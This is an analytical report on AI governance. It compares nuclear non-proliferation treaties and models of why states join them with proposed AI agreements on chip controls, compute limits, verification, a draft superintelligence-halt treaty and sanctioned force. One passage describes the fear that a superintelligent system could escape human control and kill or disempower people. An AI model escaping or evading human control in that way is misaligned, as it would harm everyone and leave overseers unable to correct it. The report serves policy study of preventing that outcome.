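Japan in the early 1970s resembled the first two cases. Ratifying meant giving up a nuclear option for little in return, and the government held back until the IAEA offered inspection terms as good as Euratom's. A Japanese bomb would also have endangered American protection and the foreign fuel Japan needed. Pakistan was in the third position. To bring it in, members would have had to raise the benefit they offered from 2.5 to more than 6, or impose a penalty of more than 3.5 for staying out.

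In the third case, if the rival joins too, the extra loss of 4 disappears and joining is again worth +0.5. Two rivals with the same numbers would therefore be content if both joined or if both stayed out, but neither would join first. Pakistan's offers to join if India did at the same time fit this pattern. India's numbers were different because China would have kept its bombs.

The example treats a country as one person with settled wishes, but India's policy changed with the head of its Atomic Energy Commission. It also holds fixed what a state loses by giving up the weapon, although South Africa's loss fell sharply once Cuban troops left Angola. It leaves out cheating, and a state that joined and secretly kept its weapon would gain at least the 2.5 without losing the 3. It also doesn't explain where the benefit for members comes from or why anyone would provide it.

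### Whom the great powers pay to join

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models the superpowers as a single buyer of restraint from other states, which come in pairs of local rivals. If both rivals disarm, each gets 0. If both arm, each gets −*c*, where *c* is the cost of building weapons. If only one arms, it gets *z* − *c*, where *z* measures the intensity of the rivalry, and its disarmed neighbour gets −*z*. Without outside help, both will arm whenever *z* is larger than *c*, although both would be better off if neither did.

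The buyer can offer a reward *a* for joining, and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out and a penalty *s* for cheating. A state joins if the reward is at least *z* − *c* − *d*, where *z* is the rivalry and *c* is the building cost. If the rivalry is 5, the building cost is 2 and the penalty for staying out is 1, the reward must be at least 2. If the rivalry rises to 9 and the other values stay the same, the reward must be at least 6.

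Whether a member cheats depends on *q*, the chance that inspectors miss it. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*. In the first of those two cases, the minimum penalty is 4 if inspectors miss half of all cheating and 13 if they miss four fifths. The penalty for cheating must also rise with the penalty for staying out, because a harsher penalty for staying out brings in states that would rather not be members.

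Verdier then asks when one treaty for everyone is cheaper than separate deals. Suppose three states would join for rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and every negotiation costs 2. A single treaty must offer all three the highest reward, so it costs 9 in rewards plus 2 for the negotiation, or 11. Separate deals cost 6 in rewards plus 6 for three negotiations, or 12. Now add a fourth state that wants 10. Raising the treaty's reward to 10 for everyone would cost 42 in total, while keeping the treaty and adding a separate deal with the fourth state would cost 23. The separate deal accounts for 12 of that, so if the fourth state's restraint is worth less than 12 to the buyer, the buyer does better to leave it out.

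This produces three groups of states. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, which ratified quickly, got more from the treaty than they needed to join. Japan, South Korea and most NATO members required something extra, usually American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan would have required concessions too large to be worth making. India's public condition for joining was that the superpowers disarm, but Verdier points out that they could then no longer have protected the second group. Meeting India's demand might therefore have kept Japan out of the treaty.

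Sweden shows how rough the sorting is. It had a weapons programme and no formal ally, and Verdier places it among the states that joined on the treaty's terms alone. In 1963 its prime minister told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and that the decision would depend on West Germany, so Sweden had a strong reason to want a treaty that bound West Germany. But Bell (2023) lists Sweden with South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded out of their programmes, and that would put Sweden in the second group.

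Verdier tested the model on how soon 157 countries ratified the treaty, leaving out the five nuclear-weapon states. In any given year, a state in a long-running armed rivalry with a neighbour was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar state without one. A formal guarantee from a superpower made ratification 71 per cent more likely. If a state's chance of ratifying were otherwise 10 per cent a year, a rivalry would lower it to about 6 per cent and a guarantee would raise it to about 17 per cent. Large and rich countries, which could most easily afford a bomb, joined more slowly.

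The guarantee result calls for some caution. In Verdier's first test, neither rivalries nor guarantees had a clear effect. The effects appeared once he treated members of the Rio Pact, the American alliance with Latin America, separately. These states joined the treaty more slowly than others, and he had no ready explanation for this. One possibility is that many of them had already renounced nuclear weapons in a 1967 regional treaty and saw less need for a second promise.

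His third group also fits the history only in part. In the model, the superpowers punish the states they exclude, yet Israel got Phantom jets, Pakistan got F-16s and India eventually got reactors and fuel. The model leaves out that the United States wanted things other than restraint from all three.

### When the great powers agree

Treating the superpowers as one buyer also assumes that they acted together, which was the hardest part to achieve. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, centre their model on that cooperation. The model combines the two old views of the NPT, as a bargain most states wanted and as a cartel the superpowers imposed.

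In Coe and Vaynman's account, most states would rather have no bomb, provided that others have none either. A few want one even if others have none, and someone has to stop them, because if they succeed, their neighbours no longer benefit from restraint. Coercion takes so much effort that the superpowers can sustain it only if nearly everyone else complies voluntarily. Each superpower also needs the other to take part. If Washington forced its allies to stay non-nuclear while Moscow let its own allies build bombs, Washington would take on the burden of coercion and weaken its own side. Coe and Vaynman trace the two governments' willingness to cooperate to their experience with France and China, allies that became much harder to manage once they had the bomb.

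They tested this on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, found support for it, and concluded that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts the part about allies. In his view, the Soviet Union worried about West Germany throughout, and the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other. The negotiating record supports him on West Germany. But his objection is about why the superpowers cooperated, and it mostly doesn't affect the argument about what their cooperation achieved.

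Other exporters had to cooperate as well. Eliza Gheorghe (2019) argues that suppliers competing to sell nuclear technology make a bomb easier to get, so the number of nuclear states depends less on what governments have signed than on whether the great powers can stop one another's companies from selling. Verdier has some evidence for this. Between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers' group was mostly idle, states were about half as likely to ratify the treaty in a given year as before or after. But the Cold War also ended in 1991, and his data cannot separate the effect of the group's revival from the effects of everything else that changed that year.

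These accounts affect how to read Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate. A party that starts a weapons programme breaks a promise, but it also faces inspectors and risks American penalties. The gap between 6.65 and 1.14 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of membership and the powers that backed it, and no one has managed to separate the two. The treaty very probably did reduce the number of nuclear states. There is little evidence of how much it would achieve without great powers willing to enforce it, because at least one was willing for most of the treaty's life.

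Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the Maddux forum, asked in 2017 whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union had, and what would happen if the United States could no longer carry the burden. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China was eroding the cooperation the system depended on. Russia and China, for example, once voted for Security Council sanctions on Iran and now oppose even discussing the case there.

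### Treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

The benefit for members in the worked example can be trade. Two later treaties require their parties to restrict trade with non-parties, and almost every state has joined each of them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. From 1990 its parties could not import these chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Later they also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals. Non-parties that could show they were obeying the rules were exempt. The protocol could not take effect until states representing two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so an outsider lost most of its market from the start.

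Such a rule becomes stronger as the treaty gains members. Suppose trade with each member is worth 0.05 in the worked example. With 30 members, the benefit is 1.5 and the net value of joining is −0.5; with 50, these rise to 2.5 and +0.5. The last states to decide therefore have the strongest reason to join, whereas under most treaties they can benefit without contributing.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The trade rules were only part of the reason. China and India, with large populations that were only beginning to buy refrigerators, stayed out at first and objected to the cost of replacing CFCs. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply, chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell, and no state had to give up anything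 it thought it needed for its survival. Because the fund and the trade rules took effect at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the nuclear case. It bans chemical weapons for everyone, including states that already had them. Its parties may not supply non-parties with the most dangerous listed chemicals, and since April 2000 they may not trade a second group, which has some industrial uses, with non-parties either. To export a third group, which industry uses in bulk, to non-parties, an exporter needs a certificate of the final use. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, warning that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect.

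Trade mattered much less to states that saw chemical weapons as part of their defence. Egypt has refused to join the convention as long as Israel remains outside the NPT, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. North Korea has not signed. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. These are the states one would expect to stay outside, based on the third line of the table, and a ban on buying certain chemicals did not bring any of them in.

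India and Pakistan, however, both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, and India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons and destroyed it under inspection by 2009. Trade may have encouraged India to join, since it has a large chemical industry. But the convention was also less demanding than the NPT. Chemical weapons were worth far less to India than nuclear ones, and the same rule applied to every member, including the United States and Russia, which had to destroy their stocks too.

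The NPT began with a much weaker rule on trade. For its first two decades, a state outside the treaty could buy nuclear technology on easier inspection terms than a member could. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap in 1992 through its own guidelines, but later exempted India from them. The other two treaties include their trade rules in the text, so a few exporters cannot privately agree to waive them for a particular buyer.

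## Where the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds and where it fails

Refusing to trade with outsiders puts pressure on them only if the members control something the outsiders need. In the nuclear case this was reactors, fuel and the equipment for making bomb material. For AI the closest equivalent is specialised chips.

Chips provide compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given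 time, and superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### What the analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different. A bomb is a weapon, while AI is software with uses across the whole economy, and private companies build most of it. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the analogy useful despite them. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others draw warnings from cases such as the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve an American lead. The plans of 1946 also show that governments have seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of an entire industry. Most of the works that consider an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits.

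This is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it does not show that a treaty like the NPT would restrain a country that wanted powerful AI. That depends on how hard it is to get the inputs, hide the work and copy the result, and on how fast a latecomer can catch up.

### Chips and fissile material

Many countries mine uranium, but only a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that these factories rely on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, whereas Pakistan learned to enrich uranium within about ten years, using copied designs and parts that its agents bought piece by piece. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want an international halt to the development of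 superintelligence.

China has the strongest reason to build its own supply of AI chips but is still far from having one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank David Feith cites in arguing for tighter controls, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of America's.

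The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit), or about 14 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. That estimate includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

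Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between nuclear technology and AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An IAEA inspector who found a gap of that proportion in a plant's plutonium accounts would raise the alarm at once. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the low smuggling estimate would supply two large training runs at once if one buyer had all the chips.

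Chips are also harder to find than fissile material because they give off no radiation. Their owner can also rent them out without moving them. A country that buys enrichment abroad has to move the uranium across a border, whereas a Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. Rimjhim Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress expects such remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. On 16 November the US government issued a rule against the practice. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need more licences.

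The United States has wavered over restricting chip sales to China, much as it did over Pakistan's centrifuges, because it wants other things from China. In January 2026 it set terms for licensing sales of certain advanced chips there. Under one condition, published in the Federal Register, a company may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

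The controls have left China with a small share of the world's compute, but its developers remain close behind American ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with a crash programme and spies at Los Alamos.

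### What a holdout can copy

A country that has built one bomb needs another load of fissile material for the next. AI developers need thousands of chips to train a model, but anyone who has the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The nearest nuclear parallel is the bomb design that Abdul Qadeer Khan's network passed around as computer files, but a buyer still had to enrich the uranium.

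Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify. Inspectors could check South Africa's account of its dismantled bombs by comparing it with the uranium that had gone into its enrichment plant. Deleting a model leaves nothing comparable to measure. Developers save many copies of the weights on many chips during training, and Barnett describes proving that none survive as an unsolved problem. A state that truthfully said it had deleted a dangerous model might have no way to prove it.

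Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model answers questions or works through tasks, and developers train a "student" model on the results. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them with another and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A student does not learn everything its teacher can do, and training it still takes compute.

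On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies said this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). They also said the companies had used many routes to get around access restrictions and had bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

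China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. In its reply, translated in full in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use on Chinese models too. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific.

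The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. For an agreement on AI, it matters more that distillation copies abilities another model already has. It helps a holdout keep up with members that keep improving their models. It would help much less if the members had stopped improving them, although the holdout could still use the copied abilities in its own research.

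### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Many proposals for restraining frontier AI limit training compute, because regulators can define the limit in advance and compute roughly tracks what a model can do. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, matching a model that first took *C* FLOP to train requires only *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. If *r* is 3, the requirement falls from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2, years.

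Threefold is near the low end of recent estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and Barnett gives threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of sixfold for models in general and ninefold for frontier models, both with very wide margins.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
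|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that these rates would continue under a limit. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs, so much of the apparent progress may have come from growth in compute. If so, a cap on training runs would itself slow the fall, and small clusters of chips would gain less than the table suggests.

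If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and never changed that limit, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still become legal to train once efficiency gains had cut the compute it needs a hundredfold. That would take 4.2 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, or 2.6 years if it fell by a factor of six. Developers could then match the most capable models of 2026 without breaking the agreement.

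A regime that monitors only large facilities could also miss dangerous training runs that need little computing power. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to complete 10²². Once a dangerous model can be trained with 10²² FLOP, any company with such a cluster could train it unobserved. Developers might evade monitoring even before then by spreading one training run over many small clusters, a technique that frontier companies are still improving.

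Nuclear inspectors have a more stable quantity to monitor than AI inspectors would. A better design can somewhat reduce the fissile material a bomb needs, but physics keeps the amount in kilograms.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. The paper notes that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. An AI treaty would need a similar power, since an amendment procedure like the NPT's could take longer than the table allows. But each reduction would bring smaller owners under inspection, and Barnett thinks the approach would fail if a single consumer chip were ever enough. His other remedy is to restrict research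 that makes training more efficient. Governments would then have to track what scientists are working on, and the NPT has no comparable rule.

### Checking what chips are doing

In 2023 Baker argued that governments could make verifying AI limits about as manageable as nuclear verification if they prepared for it. Each advanced chip might keep a tamper-evident log of its activity, which inspectors could check without seeing the owner's data or software. Companies would worry about spies, but nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so he advised starting with a limited system whose powers governments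 could extend quickly.

Some conditions are still favourable. Most of the world's AI compute is in relatively few large data centres, which draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But Barnett wrote in August 2026 that the monitoring methods Baker called for had not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to withstand attack by a state. Until the methods can do that, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. States may also keep chips in secret military data centres, and an honest government that refused to open these would look the same as one that was cheating.

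Civilian use is harder to monitor in AI than in nuclear power. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened a reactor between refuellings, and particle samples can reveal undeclared enrichment. A data centre, however, can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model by changing its software. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but customers would lose the services that run on them.

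Private companies own most of this hardware and expect large profits from it. West German and Japanese manufacturers helped delay their countries' ratification of the NPT for years over concerns about trade secrets and the burden of inspection. AI companies have more at stake, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they already do against milder regulation.

### How much one holdout matters

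A tenth country with nuclear weapons would make the world more dangerous, but the other nine could still deter it. Scher and colleagues argue that the world could not safely tolerate even one country building superintelligence. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue its developers' goals, and one that escaped human control could kill or disempower people everywhere, whichever country had built it. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. They expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Countries in the agreement that foresaw this would have a reason to resume work themselves.

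The argument depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, which experts dispute. Several works in Hatz's review contrast this disagreement with the shared alarm after Hiroshima. Governments would probably have to agree on the danger before they accepted such a halt, but agreement might not be enough, since the Baruch Plan failed despite that alarm.

Even on the most pessimistic view, a country without the means to build such a system can stay outside an agreement without undermining it, as South Sudan does with the NPT. Baker writes that non-parties must be sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. The shortage of chips keeps most countries behind today, but more of them will be able to catch up as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

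Countries can address most of the harms that AI causes or may soon cause without every country joining an agreement. The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review draw lessons from reactor safety and aviation, such as outside audits, liability for accidents and compulsory reporting of near-misses. A country that adopts these rules protects its own people from unreliable medical AI whatever its neighbours do, just as strict reactor inspection is worth having even if another country's is lax. Barnett accepts that his plan for monitoring training runs is less useful for such rules.

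AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons falls between the two, because the damage crosses borders but does not depend on superintelligence. Each developer that withholds a dangerous model removes one source of that help. But a single holdout could undo most of the benefit by publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

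## 2023 to 2026: how proposed AI agreements treat states that refuse, cheat or leave

A single state outside an AI agreement could undo much of what the agreement achieves, so drafters have to decide how to treat states that don't join. Most of their proposals rely on chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they regulate frontier AI. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a five-year agreement to limit training, which members could leave at short notice. Trager (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, wants safety standards that countries enforce through trade.

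| Design | What members get | What outsiders lose | Who judges violations | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Advanced chips | Imports of those chips | An international AI agency | Probably all future chip supplies |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips under supervision, and checks on rivals | Chips and the machines that make them | The United States and China, which must agree | A year's notice and all large chip clusters |
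| Finke | Restraint by other members | Nothing under the treaty itself | Not specified | Four months' notice and some loss of reputation |
| Trager | Trade in AI technology | That trade | A standards body that reviews national laws | Probably the same trade |

### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement adapts the NPT's export rule. An international agency would set safety rules for frontier AI and check that each country applied them to its own companies. Exporting countries would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that passed. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind, whereas India could go on using its Canadian reactor after Canada objected.

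Only a few governments would have to cooperate, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

The agreement would grow out of American export controls. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique number and report each sale to a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. Auditors would check random samples. Later chips could help prove their location by answering a coded message from a trusted server, which would time the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The exporters would cut off countries that had not joined only in the last stage.

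Belfield expected some smuggling but considered it small and insignificant under the controls of 2024. That judgement has not held up, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the American export rule of November 2026 as partly a response to public anger over Nvidia's sales to companies suspected of passing chips to China. Belfield could fairly answer that no registry or location check existed when those chips were smuggled.

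China is a harder problem. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and acknowledges that critics may call the arrangement as unfair as the NPT. He replies that export controls already deny China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to get them. But to get the chips, China would first have to accept the verdict of an agency run by its rivals.

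The United States would also have to put safety conditions ahead of sales and alliances, but its recent policy has moved in the opposite direction. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the Trump administration dropped a January 2025 licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition with eleven signatories, which gives more weight to what members can contribute, such as minerals, engineers or investment.

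Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", adds a promise of aid. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, control exports of chips and cloud computing so that outsiders could not undercut them, and share AI's benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. India's use of its Canadian reactor is a discouraging precedent for such sharing. AI may be safer to share than nuclear technology, since a member can run the service on its own chips and cut off a customer that misuses it.

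Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) use the name "NPT+" for a regime in which the leading states keep a technology from spreading and also accept norms on how they use it themselves. This would partly answer India's complaint that the NPT restrained only states without the bomb. However, a norm on use is hard to enforce against the states that lead the regime. The nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate on disarmament has had the same problem since 1970.

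### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with fifteen articles. Under Article I, parties promise not to develop superintelligence and to help stop non-parties from developing it, or at least not to obstruct the effort. Parties to the NPT promise only not to spread or acquire the bomb themselves.

Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than a hundredth the size of today's largest runs. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

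Article II treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule would avoid arguments about intent, like those over Iran's uranium. It would also put a careless company in the same category as a hostile government.

Article V would give parties 120 days to register every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility, and they would have to update the register every 90 days. Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor how parties used these chips, and parties would have to switch off any that inspectors could not check. Article VI would normally allow chip sales between parties but not to non-parties. Even a party would need American and Chinese consent to buy chip-making machines, because it might build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

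Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make training much more efficient or easier to hide, because such advances would make the limits on FLOP obsolete. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

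Several clauses of the proposed AI agreement address failures of the NPT. For the NPT's first two decades, states outside it could buy nuclear technology on easier terms than its parties could, whereas Article VI of the AI agreement puts outsiders at a disadvantage from the start. Iraq hid its enrichment work in buildings that inspectors never entered. To detect such concealment, Article X provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours, and offers asylum to people who report violations. Article III lets the head of the agreement's technical body lower the training limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency, while amending the NPT could take years.

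The limits are more equal than the NPT's, because American and Chinese companies would have to stop training large models too. But control of the agreement would be unequal, because it would be run by an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, that could act only when its members agreed. A challenge inspection would need the Council's approval, so either country could block one on its own territory, while other parties could face up to twenty a year. The two governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on routine inspections to catch each other cheating at undeclared sites.

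The Council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, who could only make recommendations, whereas an NPT amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. By joining, a country such as India would accept in advance whatever Washington and Beijing later decided. The Council could also make an exception for a country that stayed out, because the proposed treaty's Article VI sets a presumption against chip sales to non-parties rather than an absolute ban. The United States needed the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree before India could buy reactors, but only Washington and Beijing would have to agree to an exception for chips.

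A limit on training would also resemble the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. Companies that had large models when the agreement took effect could keep using them, but nobody else could lawfully train one of the same size. The effect would be milder than with nuclear weapons, because developers have published the weights of many such models.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because a few members can act quickly. They leave its final membership to negotiation and expect other powerful states to join only if the terms suit them. But each seat offered to win over another state would add a veto and make quick action harder.

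Matthew Kroenig, in an article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump’s Axis of Ignorance*, rejects such cooperation and wants the United States to press ahead in the AI race until it can trust China. The draft treaty assumes that the two countries do not trust each other, so each would have inspectors in the other's data centres. Kroenig's objection is stronger for secret military sites, which either government could keep closed to inspectors.

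### Advance consent to force

Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions" against it, whether or not that state has joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Unless the matter is urgent, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party must also state its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression.

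The argument for writing this down is that a government is less likely to take the risk if it knows the consequences. Scher and colleagues say the threat is core to the agreement's effectiveness, and think written conditions would also restrain the attacker. The ban on regime change is a sensible addition, because Muammar Gaddafi bought centrifuges despite threats and gave them up only after assurances that he could stay in power.

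Other cases are less encouraging. Iraq hid its nuclear work after the raid on Osirak, and Iran shut inspectors out of most of its plants after the bombing of 2025. These cases do not test Article XII directly, because neither government had agreed to the use of force beforehand, but a state that had not joined would not have agreed to it either.

The legal basis for attacking a non-party is weak, since a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. The Charter also takes precedence over any treaty that conflicts with it. The threat of attack would also not be believable against every non-party. North Korea deterred an attack for years with artillery alone, and a non-party with nuclear weapons would be even safer from attack.

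Article XII might also discourage honest declarations. Registering every large cluster would give potential attackers a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues count easier disabling as an advantage of concentrating chips. Iranian officials already say that inspections helped the governments that bombed their country. A party that feared an unjustified attack would have a reason to keep some chips off the register. The Council would offer it little protection, because it reviews an attack only afterwards and could not condemn the United States or China without that country's vote.

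Advance consent might still keep a limited strike between members from growing into a war, because the attacker would have to state its aims and when it would stop. It seems much less likely to deter a determined outsider, and it would probably keep some states from joining.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage rather than a treaty. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

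A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but under the AI doctrine a government would have to strike first, relying on intelligence about how far a rival had progressed. It might start a war over nothing if it struck too early, and it would fail if it waited too long. Sabotage may also achieve little, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

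### Three notice periods

| Agreement | Notice | Duties before leaving | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Explain its reasons to the parties and the Security Council | Reactors, material and know-how |
| Finke | 4 months | Show extraordinary events | Its chips and data centres |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and chip-making machines | Know-how and small clusters |

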